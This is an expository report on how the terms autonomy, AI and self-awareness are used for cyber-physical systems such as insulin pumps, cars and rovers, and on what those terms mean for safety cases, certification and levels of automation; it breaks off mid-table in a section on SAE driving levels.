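# Autonomy, self-awareness and AI in cyber-physical systems: what the terms mean and where they matter for safety assurance

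## Cyber-physical systems and safety assurance

A cyber-physical system is a system in which computation and a physical process affect each other through sensors and actuators. Cars, aircraft, factory robots, power grids and insulin pumps are examples. Engineers, regulators and sellers describe many of these systems as autonomous, intelligent or self-aware, but they mean different things by each word. The differences matter for safety assurance because someone has to show that a system is acceptably safe before it is used, and what they have to show depends on what the system can do without a person.

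Specialists use the terms "autonomy", "AI" and "self-awareness" as loosely as everyone else. A 2017 workshop at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm grouped all three into a single discussion theme. Platforms4CPS, a two-year project co-financed by the European Commission to set out a strategy for the field, held the workshop on 2 June (Törngren, 2017, *Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, opening session slides). The 22 participants came from carmaking, aerospace, rail, health, telecommunications and other fields (Törngren, *Workshop summary*).

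The notes from that discussion, Platforms4CPS's *World Café on Autonomy, AI and Self-Awareness*, list several examples under "self-awareness": cars that share data such as their speed, a warning of ice from the cars ahead, and temperature sensors in a house, from which one "can extract other information". A car that reports its speed has some information about itself, but the ice warning is about the road, and the house sensors look more like a privacy problem than an example of a machine's self-knowledge. The participants also named three potential grand challenges, none of which concerns self-awareness: a general classification of autonomy levels, an ethical basis for AI, and a way to guarantee the safety of machine-learning algorithms when nobody can understand all the ways in which they might fail. Brief notes from a day of discussion are not considered definitions, but different ideas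 are still grouped under one term. The call for papers for ETFA (2025), a conference on factory automation, describes autonomous cyber-physical systems as ones that make decisions without human intervention, adapt to changes in their environment and govern their own resources. These are at least three capacities, and a machine can have any of them without the others.

### The loop of sensing, computing and acting

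Edward Lee's *Cyber Physical Systems* (2008), an early and influential account of the field, describes systems in which embedded computers monitor and control physical processes, usually through feedback in which the computation and the process affect each other. An insulin pump, for example, changes the blood glucose level on which its next dose depends, whereas a weather-forecasting program doesn't affect the atmosphere it analyzes.

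Insulin pumps differ in how much of that loop they perform themselves. Insulin is a hormone that lowers blood sugar, and a pump delivers it through a thin tube under the skin. *Propositional Inference for IoT Based Dosage Calibration System Using Private Patient-Specific Prescription* describes the conventional design, in which a processor controls a small "basal" dose through the day. The wearer completes the loop by starting a larger "bolus" dose at mealtimes, because the pump has no sensor to detect the need for one. An automated insulin delivery system, or artificial pancreas, closes the loop by machine. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm calculates a dose, and the pump delivers it. The glucose level then falls, which the next reading reflects. Most of the hard questions concern this automated kind, which is what "the pump" will mean from here on.

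The physical part of a control loop can fail even when the software works correctly. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* lists tubes that kink, block, leak or come loose, any of which may leave the patient with less insulin than the algorithm prescribed. Glucose then stays high, and the algorithm may respond by prescribing more insulin through the same blocked tube. Lee makes a similar point about timing, noting that a C program can execute exactly as written and still miss a deadline, because C has no way to specify how long a step may take. A delay that would only annoy the user of an office computer is a failure in a braking system, and inspecting the program's logic alone would not reveal it.

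An automated road vehicle and a Mars rover are two larger examples to set beside the pump. The vehicle senses its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, classifies the objects around it, selects a path, and acts through the steering and brakes. It shares the road with people whose behaviour its designers do not control. *Self-aware Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bellman, Landauer and colleagues, 2020) discusses NASA's Curiosity rover, which is the size of a station wagon and has more than 50,000 parts. A radio signal takes between 4 and 24 minutes to travel between the rover and Earth, so no operator can steer it around a rock in real time. NASA still controls it tightly through cycles of commands, and the rover can follow up only limited kinds of unexpected observation by itself.

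Switching off when in doubt is not a safe rule for all cyber-physical systems, because the consequences of stopping vary. A rover in difficulty can often stop and wait for instructions, though even this can cause harm. A car that stops in a motorway lane endangers the traffic behind it, and an insulin pump that shuts down leaves its wearer without insulin.

### Hazard, risk and the work of assurance

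The vocabulary of safety engineering is much more settled than that of autonomy. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Body of Knowledge definitions*, a glossary from the University of York, treats a hazard as a condition of the system from which an accident can follow in the normal course of events. For example, U200 insulin is twice as concentrated as U100, and *Practical considerations for using concentrated U200 insulin in automated insulin delivery systems* warns that confusing the two could produce a twofold difference in dose, with dangerously low or high blood sugar as possible results. If a wearer puts U200 into a pump whose settings assume U100, the hazard is the wrong insulin in the reservoir. The accident is a severe drop in blood sugar during the night, which can happen without any further fault while the wearer sleeps and the pump follows its program.

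Risk combines how bad a harm would be with how likely it is. The York glossary takes the product of the two:

risk = severity × probability

On an invented severity scale, a fatal overdose scores 1,000 and a mild one scores 1. If the fatal overdose has a probability of one in a million per year of use, its risk is 0.001. A mild overdose with a probability of one in a hundred has a risk of 0.01, ten times as great, though few patients would rank them that way. To use the formula, somebody has to choose a severity scale and know the probability, which is often the harder part. Random failures, such as a worn motor, follow statistical patterns that engineers can measure. Systematic failures come from flaws in specification, design, manufacture, installation or maintenance, and these flaws can stay hidden until particular circumstances trigger a failure.

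Design flaws are common in practice. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed reports of problems with infusion pumps, a class of device that includes insulin pumps. Frequent problems included software error messages, confusing user interfaces, broken components, battery failure, alarm failure and the delivery of too much or too little fluid. Manufacturers had recorded the cause of some problems as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these to faults that better design could have corrected, according to the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014).

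Verification checks whether a system complies with its specification, while validation, in the York sense, checks whether the specification itself is correct. (Many engineers use "validation" more loosely, for whether the finished product serves its users.) For example, a specification might require the pump to suspend delivery whenever the glucose reading drops below a fixed threshold. Engineers verify the pump by feeding it low readings and confirming that delivery stops. They validate the requirement by finding out whether that threshold, with that sensor's delay, protects real patients in time. A pump can pass every verification test and still hurt people because the threshold is wrong or because nobody wrote a requirement about blocked tubes.

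Every such check assumes certain conditions. For road vehicles, these are usually called the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the designers intend the system to work, such as place, weather, speed and traffic. An automated vehicle might be designed for dry motorways in daylight at up to 100 kilometres an hour. Evidence from those conditions would not show whether it is safe in snow. Medical regulators use different terms for the same idea. The FDA asks pump makers to state the intended environment of use and the intended patients, and to explain how a portable pump withstands water, altitude and electromagnetic interference.

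Safety assurance means justifying confidence that a system is acceptably safe, and the manufacturer does most of this work. Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that the system meets stated requirements. A system can be safe without a certificate, and a certificate is only as reliable as the requirements and evidence behind it. Regulators require different things. Under the US route that most infusion pumps follow, the FDA clears a new pump if the manufacturer demonstrates that it is as safe and effective as one already legally on the market and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. This comparison gets harder to make the more the new device differs from the old one.

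### The parts of a safety case

The FDA recommends, but does not require, that pump manufacturers organise their submissions as a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Safety cases have the same parts across industries. *I came, I saw, I certified* (Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues, 2024) describes claims, arguments and evidence in cases for cars, aircraft, railways and medical devices. A much simplified example for the pump, covering one hazard, might run as follows.

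- Claim: when an adult uses the pump at home as its label directs, the risk of an overdose from the pump is acceptably low.
- Argument: an overdose can arise from insulin of the wrong strength, from a motor that keeps running after the command to stop, or from a dose calculation that is too high. The pump has a safeguard against each: a cartridge that fits only the correct insulin, an independent circuit that cuts power to the motor, and a fixed upper limit on the calculated dose. If the list of causes is complete and the safeguards work, the remaining risk is acceptable.
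- Evidence: the hazard analysis behind the list of causes, trials in which users try to fit the wrong cartridge, bench tests in which engineers force the motor to run on, and clinical data in support of the dose limit.

An argument is needed to show why these results, taken together, should be enough to support the claim. A thousand successful motor tests, for example, have no bearing on the wrong cartridge. Stating the argument also opens its weakest point to criticism, which here is the condition "if the list of causes is complete". A reviewer might ask about a false glucose reading, which leads the algorithm to a dose that is within the limit but still too large for the patient at that moment. Sivakumar and colleagues call such a gap in the claims, reasoning or evidence an "assurance deficit". Real cases are far bigger than this example, and a preliminary one they mention, for airport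 surface surveillance, ran to 200 pages.

The amount of argument needed depends partly on novelty. In an FDA presentation, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps*, Chapman (2015) quotes the agency's advice that the argument should be proportionate to the pump's potential risk, its complexity and how familiar the risks and remedies already are. A manufacturer with a new kind of dosing algorithm cannot rely on decades of experience with the old kind.

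### The assumption behind conventional certification

Conventional certification assumes that engineers can describe, before a system is used, how it will behave and what conditions it will meet. Bellman and colleagues describe the traditional approach as fully understanding a system's behaviour within an "operating envelope", a term close in meaning to vehicle engineers' "operational design domain".

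Aircraft manufacturers go to great lengths to avoid changing a certified system. In Lee's example, a company that expects to build a fly-by-wire aircraft for 50 years buys a 50-year supply of microprocessors at once, all from the same production line. A newer chip could alter the timing of the software, and the company would then have to repeat a very expensive validation and certification. The standards for airborne software also assume a system that stays the same. *Final Report - Regulatory Considerations for Adaptive Systems* finds that the test methods in DO-178B and DO-178C presuppose software that does not adapt. In 2008, after five decades of research, flight controllers with learning algorithms had still not reached commercial use, which *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) attributes to the certification process.

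There is a good case for the old methods. Rushby (2009), in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, says they have succeeded in conservative fields, where standards can incorporate lessons from earlier systems, but doubts their suitability for fields where innovation outpaces experience. The assumption was never strictly true anyway. No component is perfectly reliable, as Lee observes, and physical conditions keep arising that designers did not expect. Engineers have always compensated with margins and backups, which they can do when they have a fair idea of what they are leaving out.

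Autonomy, AI and self-awareness each make safety assurance harder. Autonomy, on most of its rival definitions, gives the machine decisions that a person might otherwise have made. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy expects the term to apply where the environment is open, the range of options is very large and the situation is uncertain, so nobody can list in advance every case to test. AI, in the form of machine learning, weakens the description of the system's behaviour. Sivakumar and colleagues point out that the safety of a learned component can depend on the examples in its training data, where developers of a traditional system would have specified safety requirements. A component that goes on learning in use may also no longer be the one the certifier examined. Self-awareness, in the computational sense, means that a system obtains and uses knowledge of its own state, abilities, goals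 and situation, and assurance must then also show that this knowledge is correct. For example, a rover that maintains its speed because it reports that its wheels are sound is safe only if the report is right. Bellman and colleagues nevertheless raise the possibility that, in some environments, a certifier ought to refuse an insulin pump that lacks self-monitoring.

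## Autonomy and automation

Automation is the use of a machine to do a task that a person would otherwise do. A washing machine automates laundry, but few people would call it autonomous. Engineers broadly agree on what "automation" means, but "autonomy" has at least five meanings in current use, and a machine can be autonomous in one sense but not in another. Unless otherwise specified, "autonomy" in this report means the capacity to choose and carry out actions toward a given goal without a person directing each step, which is a working compromise between the five meanings.

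### Five senses of the word

The simplest sense of autonomy is independence from external control. The glossary of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy includes a version of it, "able to operate independently of human control". *Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from bidt, a German research institute for digital transformation, starts from nearly the same idea but points out that fire alarms and airbags have long acted without human control. This sense barely differs from what engineers already mean by "automatic". *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026) quotes the vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which applies that word to equipment that "under specified conditions, functions without human intervention". Independence still matters to a certifier, because a system that works without a person has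 nobody there to notice that something is wrong.

Autonomy can also refer to the authority to make decisions. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy defines it as "the capability to make decisions free from human control", and explains that an autonomous system has both the capability and the authority to decide. All software makes decisions of a kind, since a program takes one branch rather than another. The Centre therefore limits the term to decisions that a person might otherwise have made and that need intelligence and an understanding of the situation, such as stopping at a red light or classifying an object as a person rather than a lamp-post. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils is automatic rather than autonomous, though the Centre admits that the boundary is not sharp. The Centre deliberately left freedom from "influence" out of its definition, although dictionaries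 often include it, because a car on a public road should be influenced by what pedestrians and other drivers do.

A system can be capable of making a decision without having the authority to act on it. Suppose that an insulin pump calculates a mealtime dose as well as any clinician, but delivers it only after the wearer presses a button. The wearer still has authority over delivery. If the manufacturer removes the button in a software update, the pump gains that authority, and the safety case can no longer rely on the wearer's check, even though the calculation is unchanged.

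Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, define an artefact as autonomous when "the course of action is established at run time, without human intervention", in response to conditions around it. They note that if autonomy only meant the absence of human intervention, a program that prints the first hundred prime numbers would be autonomous, although its designer settled every step in advance. Their contrasting example is a software agent that buys shares in the best company available. The designer writes the criteria into the code, but the agent's choice of company depends on data that arrive while it runs. If two companies tie, one version of the agent asks its user to choose, while another breaks the tie itself, perhaps by alphabetical order or with a random number. Johnson and Verdicchio consider the second version more autonomous.

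Autonomy in this run-time sense comes in degrees. A garden sprinkler with a moisture sensor has more autonomy than one on a timer, which its owner has to switch off after heavy rain. A wheeled robot that checks and waters every garden in the area has more still, but it is also less predictable because its owners can't tell which garden it is in. Johnson and Verdicchio point out that an observer needs the market data as well as the code to predict what the share-buying agent will do. If the agent breaks ties with an ordinary random number generator, the observer also needs the exact time at which the generator started. A reviewer who has only the source code is therefore much less able to predict this agent's behavior than the prime-number program's. The run-time sense is broad enough that a thermostat would also count as slightly autonomous, because it works much like a sprinkler with a moisture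 sensor.

Roboticists tend to reserve the word "autonomy" for machines that can cope with open, partly unpredictable surroundings. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti et al., 2026), a textbook that grew out of a Stanford course, defines autonomy as a robot's ability to sense its surroundings and pursue its objectives when nobody outside, particularly a human operator, is directly guiding it. The definition is meant for "unstructured and uncertain scenarios", where a robot must react and replan. Without that qualification, it would also cover a good deal of factory equipment. In classical automation, engineers arrange the surroundings so that the machine doesn't need to make such decisions. A welding robot corrects its own movements through feedback, so nobody prescribes its exact motor commands, but engineers have designed the workspace along with the robot and anticipated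 the variations it will meet. A delivery robot has to work on pavements that were not designed around it, where it will meet situations that engineers have not anticipated.

Gammelli and colleagues treat autonomy as a subset of automation, distinguished by active decision-making. Xia draws a similar line for factories, but holds that a system is either an "automaton", which works in closed and fully predictable surroundings, or an autonomous system, which works under "open and partially unpredictable input conditions", and never both. Real machines do not always fit this division. A warehouse robot might follow a fixed program at its loading bay and then find its own way around people on the shop floor. The distinction is useful for assurance because it draws attention to whether engineers can list the situations the machine will meet, which may be possible at the loading bay but is not possible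 on the shop floor.

### Self-government and the ISO/IEC definition

The fifth sense is self-government, the power to set or change one's own goals. This is close to the word's Greek origin, which *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (Rehak, 2025) traces to the self-determination of city-states. ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI terminology, also uses this sense. As bidt quotes the standard, an autonomous system can change its "intended domain of use or goal" by itself, with nobody outside it intervening, controlling it or overseeing the change.

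Read literally, this definition excludes almost every machine now in use, including most of those sold as autonomous. A robotaxi doesn't meet it, because a passenger or dispatcher picks the destination and the manufacturer fixes the operational design domain. Autopilots, factory robots and insulin pumps don't meet it either. The literal reading seems better than a looser one that counts intermediate aims as goals. More machines would qualify under the looser reading, including chess programs, which adopt aims such as winning a pawn and drop them when the position changes. But "intended" suggests the purpose that designers gave the system, and no chess program can adopt losing or playing draughts as its goal instead.

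bidt observes that the standard contradicts definitions on which people set the goals in advance. Acatech, the German academy of engineering, calls a system autonomous only if it can reach a "predetermined goal" independently and in a way that suits the situation. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly describes unmanned systems that achieve goals "as assigned by its human operator(s)" or by another system. These definitions are not strictly incompatible with the ISO/IEC one, since a machine might be able both to pursue an assigned goal and to replace it. They still give opposite verdicts on ordinary cases. A robotaxi that drives competently to an assigned address is autonomous for acatech and not for ISO/IEC.

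Goal-changing would create an unusual problem for safety assurance. If a system can change its own use or conditions, the claim in its safety case can stop covering it even though no component has failed, and the evidence for the old use may have little relevance to the new one. An assessor would need either a limit on the changes the system can make or an argument that covers every use it might adopt.

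Some writers doubt that any machine governs itself. Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, imagines a car factory that runs unaided once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots alter the design of the car to do without it. Calderonio argues that the robots decided nothing, because they executed a program that allowed for such adaptation from the beginning. A machine also cannot object to the press of the button, whereas an animal can choose whether to respond to a stimulus. The argument has some force on the question of responsibility, because it directs attention back to the people who built and started the factory. It is less useful for judging hazards, because a car with an altered design is equally dangerous whether or not the robots decided to alter it.

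### Sifakis's five functions

Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, tries to move past the dispute over what "autonomy" means by listing what an autonomous system has to do. He defines autonomy as an agent's capacity "to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means", without human help and while adapting to changes in its surroundings. He divides this capacity into five functions, illustrated here with an automated car approaching a cyclist from behind.

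- Perception interprets what the sensors deliver and removes ambiguity from it. The car classifies a patch of the camera image as a cyclist.
- Reflection builds and updates a model of the surroundings, and has nothing to do with introspection. The car's model now contains a cyclist 20 metres ahead, in the same lane, moving at 15 kilometres an hour.
- Goal management selects which goals to pursue in the present situation. Keeping a safe distance takes priority over arriving on time.
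- Planning works out how to achieve the selected goals. The car slows down, waits for a gap and overtakes.
- Self-adaptation adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning, and can change how the system manages goals and makes plans. When it starts to rain, the car revises its estimate of its braking distance and gives up overtaking.

The model that reflection maintains has to be recent as well as accurate. Gammelli and colleagues describe a four-rotor drone whose object detector processes about 30 camera images a second, while its planner produces about 10 plans a second and its three-dimensional map updates only about twice a second. A planner that relies on the map may be using information half a second old. At 10 metres a second, the drone covers 5 metres in that time, so it could hit something even if each component passed its own tests.

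Sifakis is most exact about planning. He represents the surroundings as a set of states connected by actions. The agent triggers the controllable actions, and the uncontrollable ones happen whatever the agent does. Given one state to avoid, called Bad, and another to reach, called Target, planning means finding a set of states *P* that meets three conditions:

1. Bad is not in *P*.
2. Every uncontrollable action that starts from a state in *P* leads to a state in *P*.
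3. By choosing its controllable actions suitably, the agent can reach Target without leaving *P*.

Suppose the car has to pass a parked bus, and a child may step out from behind it. If the car is passing at 50 kilometres an hour, the child's step leads to a collision. The collision is Bad, so the second condition excludes "passing at 50" from *P*. If the car is passing at 15, the same step leads to "stopped in time", from which the car can set off again and get past the bus. A safe plan therefore includes the slow pass and excludes the fast one, even though the fast one usually works.

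When there are few enough states, an algorithm can compute every acceptable plan before the system enters service, and engineers can inspect the result. Sifakis notes that when the surroundings are infinite or very complex, nobody can write out the whole controller, and theory does not guarantee that a plan exists. The agent then plans a limited number of steps ahead as it operates, using rules of thumb and ready-made partial plans. Assurance has to cover the planning method and the model of the surroundings, since there is no finished plan to check. The model may be the weaker of the two, because passing the bus at 50 meets all three conditions if the model does not include a child.

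### Five machines compared

Sifakis compares five machines, starting with a thermostat. Its surroundings are a room and a heater, and its controller switches the heater on at a minimum temperature and off at a maximum. Sifakis concludes that a thermostat is automated but not autonomous, because the designer has written the whole controller in advance for a fixed set of goals and the temperature readings need no interpretation.

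An automatic train shuttle receives numerical data on the position and speed of its cars and on the state of its equipment. Usually, a controller written in advance keeps it safe, while commands computed during the journey adapt it to changing loads and improve passenger comfort. The shuttle therefore plans and adapts to some extent, but mainly in the parts of its behaviour that matter least for safety. This makes assessment easier, because an assessor can examine the fixed controller thoroughly and the rest less closely.

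A chess robot reads the board from still images and then selects among strategies, each with its own sub-goal. Sifakis regards only its goal management and planning as difficult, because the images are unambiguous and the surroundings are fully observable and controllable, although the opponent does move half the pieces. A soccer robot must extract the position and speed of the ball and the players from moving images, and switch between attack and defence under strict time limits. It uses learning to estimate some quantities, but the rules and the pitch stay the same. A self-driving car, which Sifakis calls a robocar, needs all five functions because vehicles and obstacles enter and leave its surroundings unpredictably, traffic rules are hard to formalise, and its goals may conflict with those of other cars.

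Sifakis sets a low threshold for autonomy. An autonomous agent "uses at least one of the five functions", while a fully autonomous one performs all five by machine. A smoke detector that filters out kitchen steam arguably performs perception, and would then be autonomous. The functions are more useful than the threshold because they show which parts of a job the machine does and which remain with people. They are also independent of one another. On a single scale of autonomy, a machine that perceives well but cannot plan has no obvious place above or below one that plans well but needs a person to describe the scene.

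The table below applies the five senses of autonomy to the same machines. The classifications are inferred from the wording of the definitions, because the people who use those definitions have mostly not classified these machines themselves. The table assumes that the machines are running normally and that "goal" is read strictly.

| Machine | Independent of human control | Authority to make decisions | Course of action settled at run time | Competent in open surroundings | Sets its own goals |
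|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No | Slightly | No | No |
| Train shuttle | Yes | Doubtful | Partly | No | No |
| Chess robot | Yes | Yes, over its moves | Yes | No | No |
| Soccer robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Robocar | Yes, if nobody supervises it | Yes | Yes | Yes, within its operational design domain | No |

Independence and self-government do little to distinguish these machines, since all five are independent and none is self-governing. The disagreements are in the middle three columns. The shuttle is a doubtful case because it makes braking decisions that a human driver would otherwise make, but it runs on a closed track, where the Centre for Assuring Autonomy would generally expect the word "automatic". The chess robot has an enormous range of options but faces almost no uncertainty about the position on the board. The Centre does not try to settle such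 cases. It bases its assurance guidance on a system's particular challenges, such as whether its environment is open or closed, rather than on its label.

The insulin pump is harder to classify than any of the five. Like a thermostat, it reads a level, compares it with a target and acts. But a temperature reading gives a thermostat nearly all the information it needs, whereas a glucose reading lags behind the level in the blood and doesn't by itself reveal that a tube is blocked or that the wearer is about to exercise. The pump therefore needs something like Sifakis's reflection, a model that estimates what is happening in the body. A manufacturer who described the pump to a regulator as "just a thermostat" would be right about the loop, but would still have to show that the model is good enough.

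### Autonomy from whom, and about what

All the verdicts in the table treat autonomy as something that a machine has or lacks. Castelfranchi (1995), in *Guarantees for Autonomy in Cognitive Agent Architecture*, argues that it is a relation. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2004), in *Founding Autonomy*, develop the idea, and describe an agent as autonomous from its environment or from other agents with respect to a resource it needs and a goal it is to achieve. If it is not autonomous from them in that respect, it depends on them. A complete statement therefore has four parts:

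*X* is autonomous from *Y* as regards resource *R* for goal *G*.

Whether a robotaxi is autonomous depends on whom or what it is autonomous from, in what respect and for what goal. For the goal of reaching the station, it might be autonomous from its passenger in steering but depend on a mapping company for its road map, on satellites for its position and on a remote operator for permission to pass an unusual obstruction.

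Castelfranchi distinguishes autonomy from the environment, which is independence from stimuli, from social autonomy, which is independence from others. An airbag has practically no autonomy from stimuli, because a sufficiently violent deceleration always sets it off. A car that waits at a green light because the junction is blocked has more, since its action depends on its model of the junction as well as on the light. Castelfranchi divides social autonomy into executive autonomy, which concerns how an agent carries out a goal, and motivational autonomy, which concerns what goals it has. Nearly all the autonomy in present cyber-physical systems is executive. Rehak makes a similar distinction in describing the history of the engineering term. Production lines had precisely defined goals and means, and "autonomous" originally meant only that a machine had more flexibility about the means, while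 people still set its goals and rules.

Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that working within an organisation limits an agent's autonomy but can also increase it by giving the agent powers and resources. For example, when lorries travel close together in a convoy, each lorry behind the leader gives up the choice of its own speed. In exchange, it may receive the leader's braking signal before its own sensors could detect the braking, so it can safely follow more closely than it could alone.

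The relational view is cumbersome in ordinary speech because it needs four terms for every function, but it suits safety assurance well because each dependence is a place to look for a hazard. If the convoy loses its radio link, for example, the lorries are suddenly too close together to rely on their own sensors. Less dependence is not automatically safer, however. A car that never consults a remote operator is not affected by losing the connection to one, but it also has no operator to correct its mistakes.

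### Self-sufficiency and self-directedness

In *The 7 Deadly Myths of Autonomous Systems*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish at least two dimensions of autonomy: self-sufficiency, which is a machine's ability to look after itself, and self-directedness, which is how free it is from control by others. They therefore object to treating autonomy as a single property that a machine has more or less of.

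NASA's Curiosity rover has a lot of self-sufficiency but little self-directedness. Nobody can repair it, so it has to keep itself working between messages from Earth, but it takes its commands from those messages. A chess robot is the opposite. Nobody directs its play, and its owner may not know what it will do next, but it may be unable to recover if somebody knocks over a king, and it relies on a person to set up the board and plug it in.

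Bradshaw and colleagues hold that designers have to balance self-directedness and self-sufficiency in any system that combines people and machines. Having more self-directedness than self-sufficiency matters most for safety, because the machine is then free to act in situations it cannot handle. A chess robot with this imbalance only ruins a game, but a car that is free to choose its manoeuvres and cannot cope with a burst tyre can kill someone. The opposite imbalance also causes problems. If an insulin pump could safely correct a high glucose level overnight but has to wait for its sleeping wearer to approve the dose, the level stays high until morning.

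A system described as "highly autonomous" may be self-directed, self-sufficient or both, so an assessor needs separate evidence for each property. The assessor can usually determine self-directedness from the design, because it depends on which commands the system accepts and which actions need approval. Self-sufficiency is an ability, so it has to be demonstrated by test, analysis or experience in the conditions where people will rely on it.

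### SAE's objection to "autonomous"

The best-known attempt to end the use of "autonomous" comes from the car industry. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the source of the familiar levels of driving automation, lists it as a deprecated term. Among SAE's reasons is that the word's meaning has broadened. Researchers in robotics and AI had long used it for systems with the ability and authority to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently. People then began using it for everything a system does, until it became a synonym for "automated".

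The committee adds that this broad use hides whether a vehicle depends on communication or cooperation with other parties. If a driving system does so for important functions, such as collecting data, the committee would call it cooperative rather than autonomous. Usage is also inconsistent, since some people use "autonomous" only for full automation, others use it for any degree of automation, and some US states have written their own definitions into law. The committee's last reason comes from jurisprudence, where autonomy is the capacity for self-governance. Even the most advanced driving systems don't govern themselves in this sense, because they run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. Software for a robotaxi fleet may choose routes and even destinations, but it does so for purposes that a dispatcher has defined.

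SAE International also advises against "automated vehicle", which many people assume is the approved alternative. The system automates driving, and one vehicle may have several features that automate different amounts of it. The committee recommends phrases such as "Level 4 ADS-equipped vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system. bidt and Rehak both prefer "automated driving" for similar reasons. Public usage has been slow to change, and SAE itself publishes a magazine called Autonomous Vehicle Engineering. The magazine (2022) quotes a representative of the standard who worries that "autonomous" suggests a vehicle that decides for itself what to do. He gives windscreen wipers as a simple, admittedly exaggerated example of automation, since they keep going on their own once the driver switches them on.

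If "automated" replaces "autonomous", the same word describes both the wipers and a car driving itself in city traffic. The wipers repeat one movement that an engineer fixed in advance, whereas the car selects among manoeuvres that nobody wrote down for that particular street and moment. Gammelli and colleagues want to use "autonomy" to mark this difference between following a script and choosing.

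The SAE taxonomy partly addresses this by also recording the operational design domain. SAE International points out that driverless airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, but on courses enclosed by barriers. A Level 3 system that drives in mixed traffic and bad weather must meet much higher technical demands, despite its lower level. The operational design domain captures that difference in surroundings, but not how the system chooses its actions. Two cars could share a level and a domain while one selects from a table of prepared manoeuvres and the other computes a new trajectory several times a second. An assessor could check the first car's table entry by entry, but for the second car would have to judge the planner, the model it plans with, and the range of trajectories it might produce.

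The argument that a system following an algorithm cannot be autonomous is persuasive if autonomy means self-government, because a system that pursues the goals people give it does not set its own. It does little to show that the system makes no choices at run time. The share-buying agent follows an algorithm too, yet its designers cannot tell which company's shares it will buy without the data it receives. Like SAE, Johnson and Verdicchio worry that the public may take "autonomous" to mean out of human control, but they define the word more carefully instead of dropping it. Either policy can work for safety assurance, but an engineer who writes "automated driving" still has to state in the safety case which decisions the system makes during operation, what information it uses, and who, if anyone, can overrule it.

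## Levels of autonomy

Many engineers grade autonomy on a numbered scale, from a machine that does nothing without a person to one that needs no person. The numbers are convenient in contracts and regulations, but the main scales measure different things. Level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale for supervised machines means that the machine offers a shortlist of suggestions. On the SAE scale it means that a car drives itself while somebody is ready to take over, and on the European scale for AI in aviation it means that the system operates with little or no human intervention.

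### Who decides and who is told

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) described ten ways for an operator and a computer to share control of a remote underwater machine. Engineers usually quote the wording in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). For a mealtime dose from an insulin pump, the levels are roughly as follows.

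1. The pump gives no help, and the wearer chooses and delivers the dose.
2. The pump lists all the possible doses.
3. The pump narrows the list to a few.
4. The pump suggests one dose.
5. The pump delivers the suggested dose if the wearer approves.
6. The pump delivers the dose unless the wearer vetoes it within a limited time.
7. The pump delivers the dose and always informs the wearer afterwards.
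8. The pump delivers the dose and informs the wearer only if asked.
9. The pump delivers the dose and informs the wearer only if its software selects the event for reporting.
10. The pump decides everything and ignores the wearer.

The step from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the wearer does nothing. A wearer who falls asleep before answering gets no dose at level 5 and the whole dose at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the pump's authority over the dose stays the same and only the wearer's knowledge changes, which matters for safety because a wearer who learns of an excessive dose can eat sugar. The scale therefore combines authority and information, which a designer could vary separately.

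Parasuraman and colleagues also noticed that the ten levels mostly describe the choice of an action, which is only part of what automation does. They distinguished four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying out the action. In the pump, these are measuring glucose, predicting how it will change, choosing a dose and running the motor. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system has a profile of four levels instead of a single level. A pump that measures, predicts and delivers by itself but waits for approval of every dose is highly automated in those three functions and only moderately automated in choosing the dose.

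Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to judge a profile first by its effects on people, such as workload, awareness of the situation, overreliance on the machine and loss of skill. Designers should then consider how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be. By these criteria, the best profile for a pump may not be the most automated.

### The SAE levels of driving automation

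SAE International's taxonomy, J3016, divides the work of driving, called the "dynamic driving task", between a person and a system. The task includes steering, controlling speed, watching for and responding to objects and events, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about when and where to travel. A system's level of automation depends on how much of the task it performs, whether the person or the system performs the fallback, and whether the system has a limited operational design domain.

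- Level 0: the driver performs the whole task, perhaps with warnings or momentary help in an emergency.
- Level 1: the system either steers or controls speed, and the driver does the rest.
- Level 2: the system steers and controls speed, while the driver watches the road and supervises.
- Level 3: the system performs the whole task within its operational design domain, but a person must be ready to take over when it asks.
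- Level 4: the system also performs the fallback, so it needs nobody to take over.
- Level 5: the system does all this wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive.

A level applies to the feature in use, so one car might offer Level 1 cruise control, a Level 3 feature for traffic jams and Level 4 valet parking. Automatic emergency braking does not raise the level, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

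The April 2021 edition still appears to be in force. SAE International lists it in its catalogue, and no later edition seems to have replaced it. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021) says that this edition clarified the line between Levels 3 and 4 and added terms for remote support. In 2023, SAE International and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began revising the twin document they publish together. That revision is still under way, and the 2021 text remains the current version.

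### A stalled lorry at Levels 2, 3 and 4

Suppose a car is travelling along a motorway with a driving feature switched on, and a lorry has broken down in its lane. Under the SAE definitions, who has to do what depends on the feature's level.

| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
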